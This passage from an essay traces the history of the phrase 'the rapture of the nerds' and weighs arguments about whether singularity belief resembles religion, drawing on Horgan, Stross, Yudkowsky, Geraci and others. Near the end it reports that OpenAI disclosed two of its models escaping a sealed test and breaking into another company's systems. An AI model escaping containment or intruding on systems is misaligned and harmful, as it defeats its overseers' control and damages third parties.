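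In the same issue, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, and wrote that MacLeod "has dubbed it 'the rapture for nerds'". The editor, by contrast, wrote "of the geeks" without credit. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), a post on Andrew Sullivan's political blog, quoted Horgan's remark on 7 June as his "bottom line".

Two days later The Guardian published an interview with Stross online. *Charles Stross talks to The Guardian* (2008), an announcement from his publisher, Orbit Books, names Damien G. Walter as the interviewer. Canavan (2008), in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a blog post from the same day, quoted the key passage and took his headline from it. Stross complained that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea. He said they had turned the singularity into "magic pixie dust that could do anything", and a placeholder for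 what MacLeod had dubbed "the rapture of the nerds".

Horgan used the phrase for the singularity itself, while Stross used it for what careless writers had made of the singularity and treated Vinge's original idea as better. A reader who saw only the quotation could easily miss this difference.

### A catchphrase

Religious writers repeated the joke too. *Singularity Watch*, a blog post from First Things, a magazine of religion and public life, reported that IEEE Spectrum "playfully" called the singularity "the Rapture for geeks". The blogger misquoted Zorpette, who had written "of the geeks".

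In October 2008 the American novelist Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks*, a book whose title is a version of the phrase. The publisher, Penguin Random House, opens its description with another biblical joke, "Will the Geeks inherit the earth?" It then asks when computers will match human intelligence if they become twice as fast and capable every two years, and gives Dooling's answer as "maybe not that long". The publisher wrongly equates "twice as fast" with "twice as intelligent". Dooling's title turned the joke into a way to sell a popular book about AI to people who might find the subject dry.

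In early 2009 a reader of Soft Machines, a blog about nanotechnology, wrote "I love the expression 'rapture of the nerds'" without attributing it to anyone. In May The New York Times credited it to MacLeod, almost certainly in John Markoff's article "The Coming Superbrain". Later that month a technology commentator used the phrase as the title of a talk on Radio New Zealand. In his notes, it.gen.nz's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009), he wrote that "more sober commentators" use the name "the technological singularity", and that MacLeod coined the phrase, "I think to lampoon the rather breathless enthusiasm for uploading into a machine".

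Researchers also made the comparison seriously. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz, quoted in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, said technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture.

The shortest version, "nerd rapture", comes from January 2010. In *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010), a discussion on the community website MetaFilter, one member argued that anybody who expects to reach a better world through transcendence is "in religious territory". A few minutes later another member replied only "nerd rapture". Nine people marked that comment as a favourite, compared with two for the earlier one. Horgan used the joke again that year in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, where he called the singularity a "cult" and said it was also known as the "rapture of the geeks". He had written "for nerds" and credited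 MacLeod in 2008, but this time he used Zorpette's wording and credited nobody.

### "A skeptic, not a hater"

Stross and Doctorow meanwhile turned their novellas into a novel. In Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011), Stross said it was nearly finished and that one of them had first suggested working together in 2003 or 2004. Those dates must be slightly late if "Jury Service" appeared in 2002. The novel came out in September 2012 as *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and many readers since then have known the phrase primarily as the book's title.

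Stross and Doctorow were less harsh about the singularity than their title suggests. R. U. Sirius, a writer who took part in the WELL discussion that month, said he had expected the book to be "a bit more savage". Stross replied that they had not meant the first novella as a critique of singularitarians. By the time they did want to criticise them, he said, the story was already set in a world where the singularity had happened, which made it hard to be savage about people's dreams of it. Doctorow called the book's attitude "measured ambivalence", and said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. Stross told Doctorow and colleagues that if the Rapture of the nerds happened tomorrow and everyone uploaded to "AI heaven", he would find it "kind of cool". He described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater", but said he wouldn't call himself an optimist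 either.

### The known uses, 1999 to 2012

| Date | Wording | Who and where | Credit to MacLeod? | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | "the Rapture for Nerds" | Shalizi, review of the novel | Yes, as its author | Friendly |
| By January 2005 | "The Rapture of the Nerds" | Stross and Doctorow's paired novellas, listed in Locus | On Doctorow's website | Playful |
| August 2005 | "geeks, and their Rapture too" | The Stone City, a blog | No | Hostile |
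| November 2005 | "The Rapture for Nerds!" | Sullivan, on Usenet | Yes, with the novel | Friendly to the nerds |
| July 2007 | "for Nerds" and "of the nerds" | The American Interest | Yes, with the novel | Amused |
| July 2007 | "the rapture of the nerds" | Doctorow, column in Locus | Yes | Sceptical |
| June 2008 | "the rapture of the geeks" | Zorpette, in IEEE Spectrum | No | Hostile |
| June 2008 | "the rapture for nerds" | Horgan, quoted by The Dish | Yes | Hostile |
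| June 2008 | "the rapture of the nerds" | Stross in The Guardian, quoted by Canavan | Yes | Critical of other writers |
| After June 2008 | "the Rapture for geeks" | First Things | No, credits IEEE Spectrum | Amused |
| October 2008 | *Rapture for the Geeks* | Dooling's book, from Penguin Random House | Not in the title | Playful |
| Early 2009 | "rapture of the nerds" | A reader of Soft Machines | No | Amused |
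| May 2009 | "the Rapture of the nerds" | The New York Times, quoted by a reader in Doctorow and colleagues | Yes | Neutral |
| May 2009 | "the Rapture of the Nerds" | it.gen.nz, notes for a radio talk | Yes | Wry |
| January 2010 | "nerd rapture" | A member of MetaFilter | No | Mocking |
| 2010 | "rapture of the geeks" | Horgan, in Scientific American | No | Hostile |
| September 2012 | *The Rapture of the Nerds* | Stross and Doctorow's novel | Stross says MacLeod got it elsewhere | Ambivalent |

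Some of the increase after 2004 may have come from more people writing on the web and more of their pages surviving. But Kurzweil's success probably explains a good part of it. In 2000, few people discussed the singularity enough to need a nickname for it, but by 2008 editors were commissioning whole issues about it.

"Of the nerds" never fully replaced "for nerds". The older wording lasted longest among people who had the novel in mind, such as Shalizi and Sullivan. The SF Encyclopedia also gives the novel's line as "the Rapture for nerds", which supports Shalizi's version. Horgan still used "for nerds" in 2008, but without naming the book. "Of the nerds" starts with Stross and Doctorow, and their title is the most likely reason it became more common, although people may also have been saying it aloud for years.

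None of the journalists and bloggers who wrote "geeks" instead of "nerds" credited MacLeod. They may never have heard of him, or they may have felt that they were no longer quoting anyone once they had changed a word.

### How Ellen's line became MacLeod's opinion

The people who did credit MacLeod attributed the line to him rather than to his character, a more important change than any to the wording. In the novel, the line belongs to Ellen Ngwethu, a soldier who hates the post-humans and may be about to murder all of them. The American Interest wrote that MacLeod "tagged" the singularity with the phrase, though it did name the novel. Doctorow's column says he "calls" it that, in the present tense, as if it were his settled view. Horgan and Stross both used "dubbed". The New York Times wrote that he "described the idea of the singularity" in those words, and the radio talk added that he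 was probably mocking people. These accounts left out Ellen and the fact that in her world the nerds got what they wanted.

Journalists had an obvious reason to leave her out, because "the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod" needs less explanation than a twenty-fourth-century soldier. His profession also made the line more useful, since a science fiction writer who calls the singularity a Rapture sounds like an insider admitting what the others won't. Horgan used him this way, stating that the singularity was a religious vision and giving MacLeod's supposed verdict in the next sentence. The SF Encyclopedia avoids the misattribution by describing the phrase as "the words of a character" in the novel.

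The attribution had some basis. MacLeod returned to the image in *Newton's Wake*, and Doctorow and Stross both know him, so they may have heard him call the singularity a Rapture in conversation. But no known article or interview has him saying it in his own voice, and he was gentler about such hopes when he spoke to *Locus* in 2000. The many credits to him are also weak evidence, because most of the writers don't say where they found the line, and some of them had probably read one another.

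The WELL discussion shows how easily people lose track of such a source. The reader who had guessed that the phrase came from one of Stross's novels found the sentence in The New York Times and decided this "must have been" where he had read it. Stross posted his correction five minutes later, to a much smaller audience than the newspaper's.

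## What does the phrase accuse people of, and how did singularitarians answer?

The joke makes four accusations. "Rapture" implies that the singularity is a religious idea, that people believe in it because they are afraid to die, and that they are waiting passively for it to save them. "Nerds" adds that they are socially awkward men whom nobody else needs to take seriously. Critics have argued for each accusation at length, and singularitarians answered some better than others.

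### A religion in disguise

*The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008), the IEEE Spectrum article that credits MacLeod with the phrase, gives the fullest argument for calling the singularity religious. Most of the article is about the brain.

Horgan reported that singularitarians had worked out how fast a computer must be to match a brain. If a brain has a quadrillion connections between its cells, and each handles ten signals a second, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan agreed that computers would soon be that fast. He didn't think speed would let anyone upload a mind, because scientists have no idea what rules turn the signals into a thought. He calls these rules the neural code.

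He explained the problem more fully in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a 2016 update of the article. In the simplest possible code, only how often a cell fires matters, so the patterns 010101 and 100011 send the same message because the cell fires three times in each. If timing matters too, the patterns send different messages, and the brain can carry far more information. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that genes and hormones also do some of the processing, in which case ten quadrillion operations is much too low. Rose imagined a device that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus go by. He argued that it still couldn't show what he was feeling unless scientists also knew his life history, including the bus that almost ran him over as a child.

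Horgan concluded that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and move it elsewhere, so the singularity was religion rather than science. His survey of brain research gives good reason to doubt that uploading will come soon. Rose's bus example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because copying something doesn't require understanding it. A photocopier can reproduce a letter in any language, and the robot surgeon in Moravec's story never interprets a thought. Copying a brain would still require capturing the right physical details, and if Rose is right about genes and hormones, there are a great many.

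The step from brain science to religion is much weaker. Horgan treated uploading and machine intelligence as one idea, as the joke does, but engineers could build an ultraintelligent machine without deciphering the neural code. He similarly mistook Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil, and admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had interviewed him badly in 2008 as a result. Horgan also wrote in 2008 that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs unless somebody explicitly programmed them to. Within a few years computers had learned to do this from examples, and he left the point out of the 2016 version. Even if he had been right about everything, he would only have shown that the singularity was a bad forecast, which doesn't make it a religion.

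Bringsjord and his co-authors (2011) made the charge more carefully, arguing that a respectable belief has to follow either the evidence or sound reasoning. They thought some religious beliefs pass this test but belief in the singularity does not, so it could only be "a religious view of the lowest order". Part of their evidence was how poorly computers of the time handled ordinary language, which few people would now offer as an argument against machine intelligence.

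Damien Broderick posted his answer in July 2007, under the column in which Doctorow repeated the joke. Most of it was a passage he had written in 1996, before either attack, for his own book on the singularity. He pointed out that nobody expects Jesus to turn up at the singularity, and called the idea "a metaphor drawn from science", specifically from the steep curve of an exponential graph. He also complained that Vinge had dealt with the comparison twenty years earlier. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge had called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the end of the millennium should coincide with objective evidence of an approaching singularity.

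Broderick's mathematics isn't quite right. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes infinite, so no date on it is special. A true singularity requires growth that becomes infinite at a particular moment. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide to the movement from before 2005, describes a process that would produce one. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then designs the next one in half the time. If the first design takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series is over within four years.

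No real machine could follow the series to its end, because physics limits how fast a processor can run. Worley's example also assumes that each doubling is as easy as the one before. But anyone can find and debate these weak points, whereas a Christian who expects the Rapture relies on a promise in scripture. Broderick was therefore right that the idea has a scientific pedigree and that its supporters offer reasons people can check.

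He didn't show that people hold it in a scientific spirit. He admitted that everything beyond the curve itself was guesswork mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads", and the joke was about that hope and dread. It also doesn't help much that Vinge noticed the resemblance first, since he called it an accident without giving any reason to think it was one.

Some later rebuttals probably did more harm than good. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), an enthusiast who writes as Singularity Utopia compared the critics' logic to calling a car a cheetah because both are fast. The logical point is fair, but the same writer announced that the days of "irrational bunkum" were ending and that humans would soon surpass the powers people once attributed to God. Readers who already compared the singularity to the Rapture probably still did after reading this.

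The cheetah argument works better against First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, a religious critic's list of similarities written on the eve of a predicted Second Coming. One similarity is that both events happen at a specific moment, which is also true of an eclipse. Another, that both give believers hope of defeating death, is harder to dismiss.

Not everyone took the comparison as an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agreed with another writer that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

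Kurzweil had taken up the subject in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), responding to the writer George Gilder, who had described his ideas as a substitute for people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil granted at least apparent similarities but said he had never gone looking for a replacement religion. As an inventor, he had started studying technology trends to time his inventions. This is a believable account of where his charts came from, but the same book includes a conversation that is useful to his critics. In it he tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion", since one of the main roles of the old ones was to make sense of death. He wanted the new one to have no charismatic leader.

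### Fear of death

In his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue, Glenn Zorpette accused singularitarians of choosing predicted dates that suited them. He wrote that someone obsessed with dying has no use for a conscious machine 400 years from now and wants one within about 25 years. He gave several reasons for disbelieving Kurzweil, including bad neuroscience and wild extrapolation, but he objected "most of all" that believers predicted enormous advances in a period just short enough to save them.

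Horgan was more sympathetic. He was 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, when he wrote the first version of his article, and he said he would love to believe in the singularity himself. He found the "yearning for transcendence" behind the belief easy to understand.

The standard reply is that this is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim false because of where it came from or why people believe it. Messerly (2016) made this reply to Horgan in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, writing, "I can want things to be true that turn out to be true." He added that there is no evidence for religious immortality, while Horgan himself had accepted that cracking the neural code might make uploading possible.

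Messerly was right about the logic but unfair to Horgan, who had not argued that the singularity was false because people yearned for it. Horgan first argued from brain research that it was far-fetched, then used the yearning to explain why clever people believed in it anyway, which is a legitimate order. C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the reverse, explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. Zorpette comes closer to this, because although he mentioned technical flaws, he told readers "we all know it's wrong" before explaining any of them.

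A month after Horgan's article appeared, Yudkowsky published *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), which is about beliefs in general. His main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a very unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but this stopped mattering once experiments confirmed the ring. Without such clear evidence, Yudkowsky thought, people have to consider where an idea came from, and they are right to distrust a source with bad motives. Hal Finney, the Extropian, suggested calling the proper use of this method "the genetic heuristic". Yudkowsky illustrated the improper use by imagining someone who calls the Wright brothers liars on the grounds that flight is a religious idea.

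A person's motive is evidence about how far to trust their judgement. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance of a singularity by 2045, and you learn that a well-informed engineer expects one. If such engineers are four times as likely to expect it when it really is coming as when it isn't, you should raise your estimate to about 31 percent. If you then discover that this engineer is terrified of dying and would have expected a singularity whatever the evidence, you should disregard the engineer's opinion and return to 10 percent. You shouldn't go lower, because one engineer's fear of death has no effect on how fast computers improve.

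The accusation matters most where readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgement. Anyone can check a chart of processor speeds, whatever its author hoped to find, but no chart shows whether a machine will match human intelligence in 2045 or 2145. A forecaster who would be dead by the later date has an obvious reason to prefer the earlier one. Zorpette was right to question forecasters' motives here, but he offered no data on whether they choose dates within their own lifetimes. Researchers later tested this.

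A motive can also affect which arguments people hear. Somebody who wants to live forever will collect reasons for optimism and may never look for objections. Even if each reason is sound, the collection as a whole could be misleading. A reader can correct for this only by seeking out the other side.

Sceptics have feelings about death too, and if wanting to live for ever makes a person's forecast suspect, wanting not to should do the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued against an early singularity in *The Singularity Is Far*, wrote that emotion and experience coloured his view as much as Kurzweil's, so he thought both of them had a duty to give reasons that other people could refute. A blogger who reprinted the opening of Horgan's article called the singularity "wishful thinking" and added, "I like my body, and the knowledge that I will one day die."

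By this standard, Kurzweil's 2005 defence of himself was also beside the point. He answered a charge about the origin of his beliefs by describing a more respectable origin, but whether a belief began in a fear of death or in a business plan doesn't determine whether it is true.

### Waiting to be saved

The joke implies that singularitarians wait idly for the Singularity, as Christians wait for a Rapture they cannot bring about. The Extropian Max More shared this worry. In an exchange with Kurzweil published on Kurzweil's website in February 2002, he warned that "passive singularitarians" might take over the idea of the Singularity and treat it as a future rapture. More had fundamentalist siblings, which gave him more reason than most to notice this danger.

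The two men also discussed whether the singularity would be a wall that nobody can see past, a world ruled by superintelligent machines, or a gentler "surge" into a life without ageing. People have the most excuse for waiting if it is a wall, because they can't prepare for something they can't foresee, and less if it is a surge, which consists of inventions that somebody has to make.

Kurzweil took an active approach to his own ageing. He told people that he had adopted an anti-ageing regimen so that he would "live long enough to live forever".

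The singularitarians around Yudkowsky already had an answer in the definition of their name. In his guide, Worley defined a singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", so a person who merely expected it didn't qualify. He hoped some readers would help to write the code for a seed AI "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter". He also wrote that the singularity was inevitable, but he meant that it would arrive, not that it would go well. He still saw a need for work because he thought that such an AI, if engineers built it straight away, would very probably be unfriendly, stupid or evil. The work was meant to improve those odds.

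Yudkowsky held the same view. A reporter who heard him speak at a transhumanist conference in 2007 wrote that he considered it crucial to build a "friendly" superintelligence before somebody else built a malevolent one. On this view, what people do beforehand decides whether the outcome is good or bad. This is the singularitarians' most successful reply, because no version of the Rapture works like that.

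Worley's answer has two weaknesses. The first is that he opposed waiting only when it came to AI. He advised singularitarians to concentrate on the technologies that lead to the singularity and leave other advances until afterwards, when they would be either unnecessary or easy. Anyone who took this advice would be passive about nearly everything else, from disease to poverty. Horgan objected to this passivity, calling the singularity an escapist fantasy and urging engineers and scientists to work on problems such as famine, climate change and AIDS. Messerly replied that the neural code was worth cracking because that might help solve most other problems. But Horgan could make the same complaint about this reply, which also puts off the other problems until after a breakthrough.

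The other weakness of Yudkowsky's reply is that it distinguishes his singularity from the Rapture but not from religion in general, since many religious people aren't passive either. One reader of Doctorow's column said the singularity reminded her of *tikkun olam*, the Jewish idea that people have a duty to repair the world and so bring on the messianic age. Before Darby's scheme caught on, most American evangelicals expected the church to reach the millennium through its own struggle.

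It also exposed him to a different insult. Singularitarians who try to build the future, rather than wait for it like a congregation, can sound as if they see themselves as the messiah. Dale Carrico, a long-standing critic of transhumanism, went through the conference report line by line on his blog Amor Mundi. He summed up Yudkowsky's plan to build a friendly superintelligence before anybody else built a dangerous one as "So, by God, let it be MEEEEE."

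### "And, yes, they're all men"

Horgan named Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil as examples of singularity enthusiasts and remarked, "These guys—and, yes, they're all men—are serious." He didn't say why it mattered that they were all men. The reporter at the 2007 conference noted that most members of the World Transhumanist Association were white, middle-aged men, and Carrico's only comment on this was "Mm-hm."

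Carrico's argument was political. He thought transhumanists treated progress as something technology delivers by itself, without ordinary people having to argue over who gains and who loses. He thought this suited the rich and powerful, even when the transhumanists themselves were on the left. He had plenty of examples from the conference. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told the reporter that ordinary citizens "wouldn't know what to do with eternal life". Kurzweil, who opposed regulating new technology, told the audience he didn't recall a vote on whether there should be an internet.

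A commenter who had helped found the Immortality Institute, a group that promotes longer lives, called all this *ad hominem*. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic bomb test, insisting that the bomb couldn't work because it would help the wrong politicians. It would have exploded anyway, he wrote, since bombs obey "the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric". For readers who thought the movement was a cult, he recommended "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", a rebuttal by Steven Kaas.

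The atomic bomb is a good counterexample to the idea that a technology is impossible because unpleasant people want it. But Carrico was mainly asking who should decide how a technology is used, and the character and politics of its promoters do matter to that question. Correctly predicting that the bomb would work didn't make the physicists of 1945 the right people to decide where to drop it.

In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander angrily attacked this style of criticism in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, a response to the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's Boston Review article "Know Thy Futurist". O'Neil had sorted futurists into four groups by whether they were optimists or pessimists and whether they believed in a singularity. By Alexander's account, she described each group's race, sex, wealth and sexual frustrations in detail but hardly mentioned their reasons.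 The group that came out best, the pessimists who didn't believe in a singularity, also had the most women, gay men and people of colour. He complained that she never argued that a singularity would or wouldn't happen, and he doubted that she knew what the word meant, because her examples included ordinary medical breakthroughs.

To show what was wrong with the method, Alexander imagined someone who divides climate scientists into those who worry about drowned cities and those who worry about stronger hurricanes, then asks which side is right. He joked that Boston Review's readers would say they couldn't know until they heard the scientists' ethnicity. He also denied that O'Neil's groups were enemies. People mainly interested in superintelligence had organised a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar in California and invited leading experts on algorithmic bias. Such bias, in which automated decisions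 treat some groups unfairly, was the main concern of the group O'Neil favoured.

Alexander was right on the main point. Whether a machine can improve its own design doesn't depend on who finds the idea exciting, so calling people "nerds" gives no evidence about whether the forecast is true. But he was less generous about what O'Neil could reasonably have meant. Well-off men may well overlook dangers that mostly affect other people, and a movement made up largely of such men could be right about superintelligence and still neglect problems that matter more to everybody else. A critic can make this argument by examining which problems the movement works on, without speculating about anyone's sex life.

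Enthusiasts disagreed about whether "nerd" was an insult. Singularity Utopia objected to it, writing "I assure you I am not a geek." Anne Corwin, who commented on Carrico's post, called herself a "card-carrying" member of a Nerd Clique. She guessed that many transhumanists had grown up with nobody around who wanted to talk about robots or lasers. They had found each other online and, because they were used to not being understood, made up their own vocabulary. She thought Carrico often mistook for elitism the habits of people who had never learned to talk to anyone else. She more or less accepted the stereotype, but without the contempt. Her explanation also suggests why the movement was so easy to mock, since outsiders encountered its strange vocabulary before its arguments.

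### Changing the vocabulary

The word "singularity" was itself part of the problem, because people used it for several incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay called "Three Major Singularity Schools", separated three of them. Each has a modest main claim and a bolder one:

| School | Main claim | Bolder claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions in advance | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
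| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | The process feeds itself and quickly reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

He argued that the modest claims support one another but the bold ones conflict. A forecaster who uses a smooth curve to describe life in 2099, long after machines have overtaken people, contradicts Vinge, who thought nobody could see that far. The forecaster also contradicts Good, because progress should depart from the curve once machines are doing the inventing. Worley had run into this difficulty in his guide, where he told readers that nobody could know what life would be like after the singularity, and then that they could expect an end to pain and suffering.

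Yudkowsky disliked it when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He disliked a fourth meaning even more, which he called "Apocalyptism" and blamed on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. In his parody, they hear that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" and conclude, "It's geek religion, man." He wrote this nine months before the IEEE Spectrum issue, so he already knew the accusation well.

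This is a good answer to anyone who mocks the singularity without saying which kind. It is a weaker defence of the whole movement, because many enthusiasts believed in a mixture of the different ideas. Worley's guide is evidence that insiders mixed them up too.

Yudkowsky's own school had the advantage of describing a mechanism. He compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction because the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If it is even slightly above one, the process keeps growing until it hits a physical limit. A critic can object on technical grounds that the true average is below one, but calling the idea a "geek religion" does not strengthen that objection.

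His circle increasingly preferred Good's old term, "intelligence explosion". The *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers about "friendly AI" for the public, warns that "singularity" can mean many things and lists Yudkowsky's three meanings in reverse order, with "intelligence explosion" first. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, asking how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

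The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its announcement, the institute explained that it had agreed to the change when it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before. Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, a separate organisation, and the change was meant to stop people confusing the two. The institute also said the new name described its work better, and neither reason had to do with religion or ridicule.

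In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided the word "singularity". He wrote that people had used it in too many different senses, and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he thought he could be clearer by writing about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead. "Millenarian" describes people who expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, so Bostrom was avoiding the same associations that MacLeod's character mocks.

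The joke may have helped to create that aura, since the press had been repeating it for six years by then. But Bostrom didn't mention it, and Kurzweil's promises of immortality would have been enough to create the aura. In 1996, two years before *The Cassini Division* came out, Yudkowsky already wanted to keep the idea of the singularity apart from the movement's cult image. The reasons these people gave were confusion between organisations, vagueness and utopian associations. There is no evidence that the phrase made anyone change their vocabulary.

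The change didn't last everywhere. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), who reported the remark in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, disagreed with him. Altman also said he had been "waiting for this my whole life", though his own company was building it. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into another company's systems. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus had to go through several definitions to argue that none of them applied yet. He wrote that technology hasn't grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the machines off. People also plainly haven't merged with AI through brain implants, which is what Kurzweil had told Time magazine the singularity would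 involve.

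## Does belief in a singularity resemble religious belief?

The best-known books about the singularity tell a story much like the Christian one. It is harder to show that people believe the story for religious reasons, or that it came from Christianity. These are separate claims, because two stories can have similar plots without having the same origin or being believed for the same reasons. Flood myths from distant countries, for example, may resemble each other only because rivers flood everywhere.

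### "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College, has examined the comparison most closely. He gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to the hope, common in popular books on robotics, that people will escape death by moving their minds into machines. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements that these books share with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Writers of both kinds feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it.

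Geraci compared his main modern sources, two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, with Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish texts such as 4 Ezra. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel in detail. In the ancient texts, evil powers make good people suffer, but God is about to defeat them and found a new kingdom. Human bodies are tainted with sin, so the saved receive glorified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the enemy is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. Evolution replaces God as the force that guarantees victory, and people live for ever as software in cyberspace.

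Both authors even expect the dead to return, simulated by future machines so accurately that the copies will be as good as the originals. Kurzweil has his own father in mind, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his argument that such a copy would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out another parallel. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. In the robotics books, technology first makes earth a paradise and then eliminates biological life.

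This is good evidence that the stories are alike, at least in a handful of books. The likeness doesn't extend to every author Geraci considered. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Some of the parallels are also loose. "Alienation" here mostly means resenting forgetfulness and death, which many people do without expecting an apocalypse. Nothing in Geraci's summary of Moravec and Kurzweil corresponds to God's judgement of the wicked.

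Geraci also calls these hopes "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", although he concedes that nobody could have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. Followers of Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, find sacred power in objects as well as living things, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Religion in Japan seems to have helped people welcome robots into ordinary life, without the promise of escape from the body.

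If hopes about robots differ from one religion to another, religion may well have shaped them. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and two countries are a very small sample. Geraci himself wrote that the subject needed considerably more data.

### What the fieldwork found

In 2007 Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old university, where many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that most Western robotics research does not depend on these claims.

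Geraci then surveyed robotics hobbyists, mainly through robots.net, and found that 30 percent of respondents had read at least one of the books. This shows how popular the books were among people who chose to answer, but not how many readers believed them. His later book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), also draws on interviews with AI researchers and with users of the online virtual world Second Life.

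Geraci thought belief in the singularity was more common among AI researchers than among roboticists. Part of his evidence was a remark by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, that singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops. This is more or less the same joke as "the Rapture of the nerds", so it is weak evidence that the joke is accurate. Geraci also took the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum as a sign of the idea's growing importance, though he acknowledged that most of its contributors were sceptical.

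### Does science fiction make converts?

In *There and Back Again*, Geraci (2011) argues that science fiction spreads transhumanist hopes of salvation. By his account, the genre turned against uploading and technological immortality in the 1980s but came to favour them in the twenty-first century. His two main examples are Stross's *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. He thus presents Stross and Doctorow as spreading these hopes shortly before they published a novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

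Geraci knew that neither book promotes uploading. In *Accelerando*, greedy machines use uploaded human minds as currency, and the plot of Doctorow's novel centres on a murder at a Disney park. He argued that such stories still make uploading seem familiar and comfortable, and so easier to believe in. The students at Carnegie Mellon had learned of the idea from fiction. But familiarity doesn't always lead to belief. Vampire novels have made vampires familiar, yet few readers believe in them, and Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, called himself a sceptic. Geraci didn't compare readers' beliefs before and after they read the books.

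Geraci calls these stories "authentic fakes", the historian David Chidester's term for something that isn't a genuine religion but does some of what a religion does, such as giving people a community and a sense of purpose. Chidester defines religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism fits that definition almost automatically, but so do superhero comics and a good deal of philosophy. Most transhumanism doesn't fit a definition that requires gods or worship. Because the label depends so much on the definition, the shared features that Geraci lists are more informative.

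### An insider's history

James Hughes, a transhumanist who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Nick Bostrom, argued in 2012 that people have always combined the hope for a better society with the hope for longer lives. He cited the Babylonian story of Gilgamesh, who goes looking for immortality, the prophecies of Isaiah, and a Buddhist text in which people will one day live for 80,000 years. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and William Godwin later looked to science instead, expecting reason to conquer disease and eventually death. In the twentieth century the biologist Julian Huxley supplied the word "transhumanism".

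Hughes makes a better case than Geraci that belief in a singularity descends from religious belief, because he names people who link the prophets to the programmers. One of them, Huxley, even said the world needed "a new religion" based on evolution. But Hughes's Babylonian and Buddhist examples also weaken Geraci's claim, because they suggest that people can arrive at much the same hopes without Christianity, perhaps from the fear of death alone.

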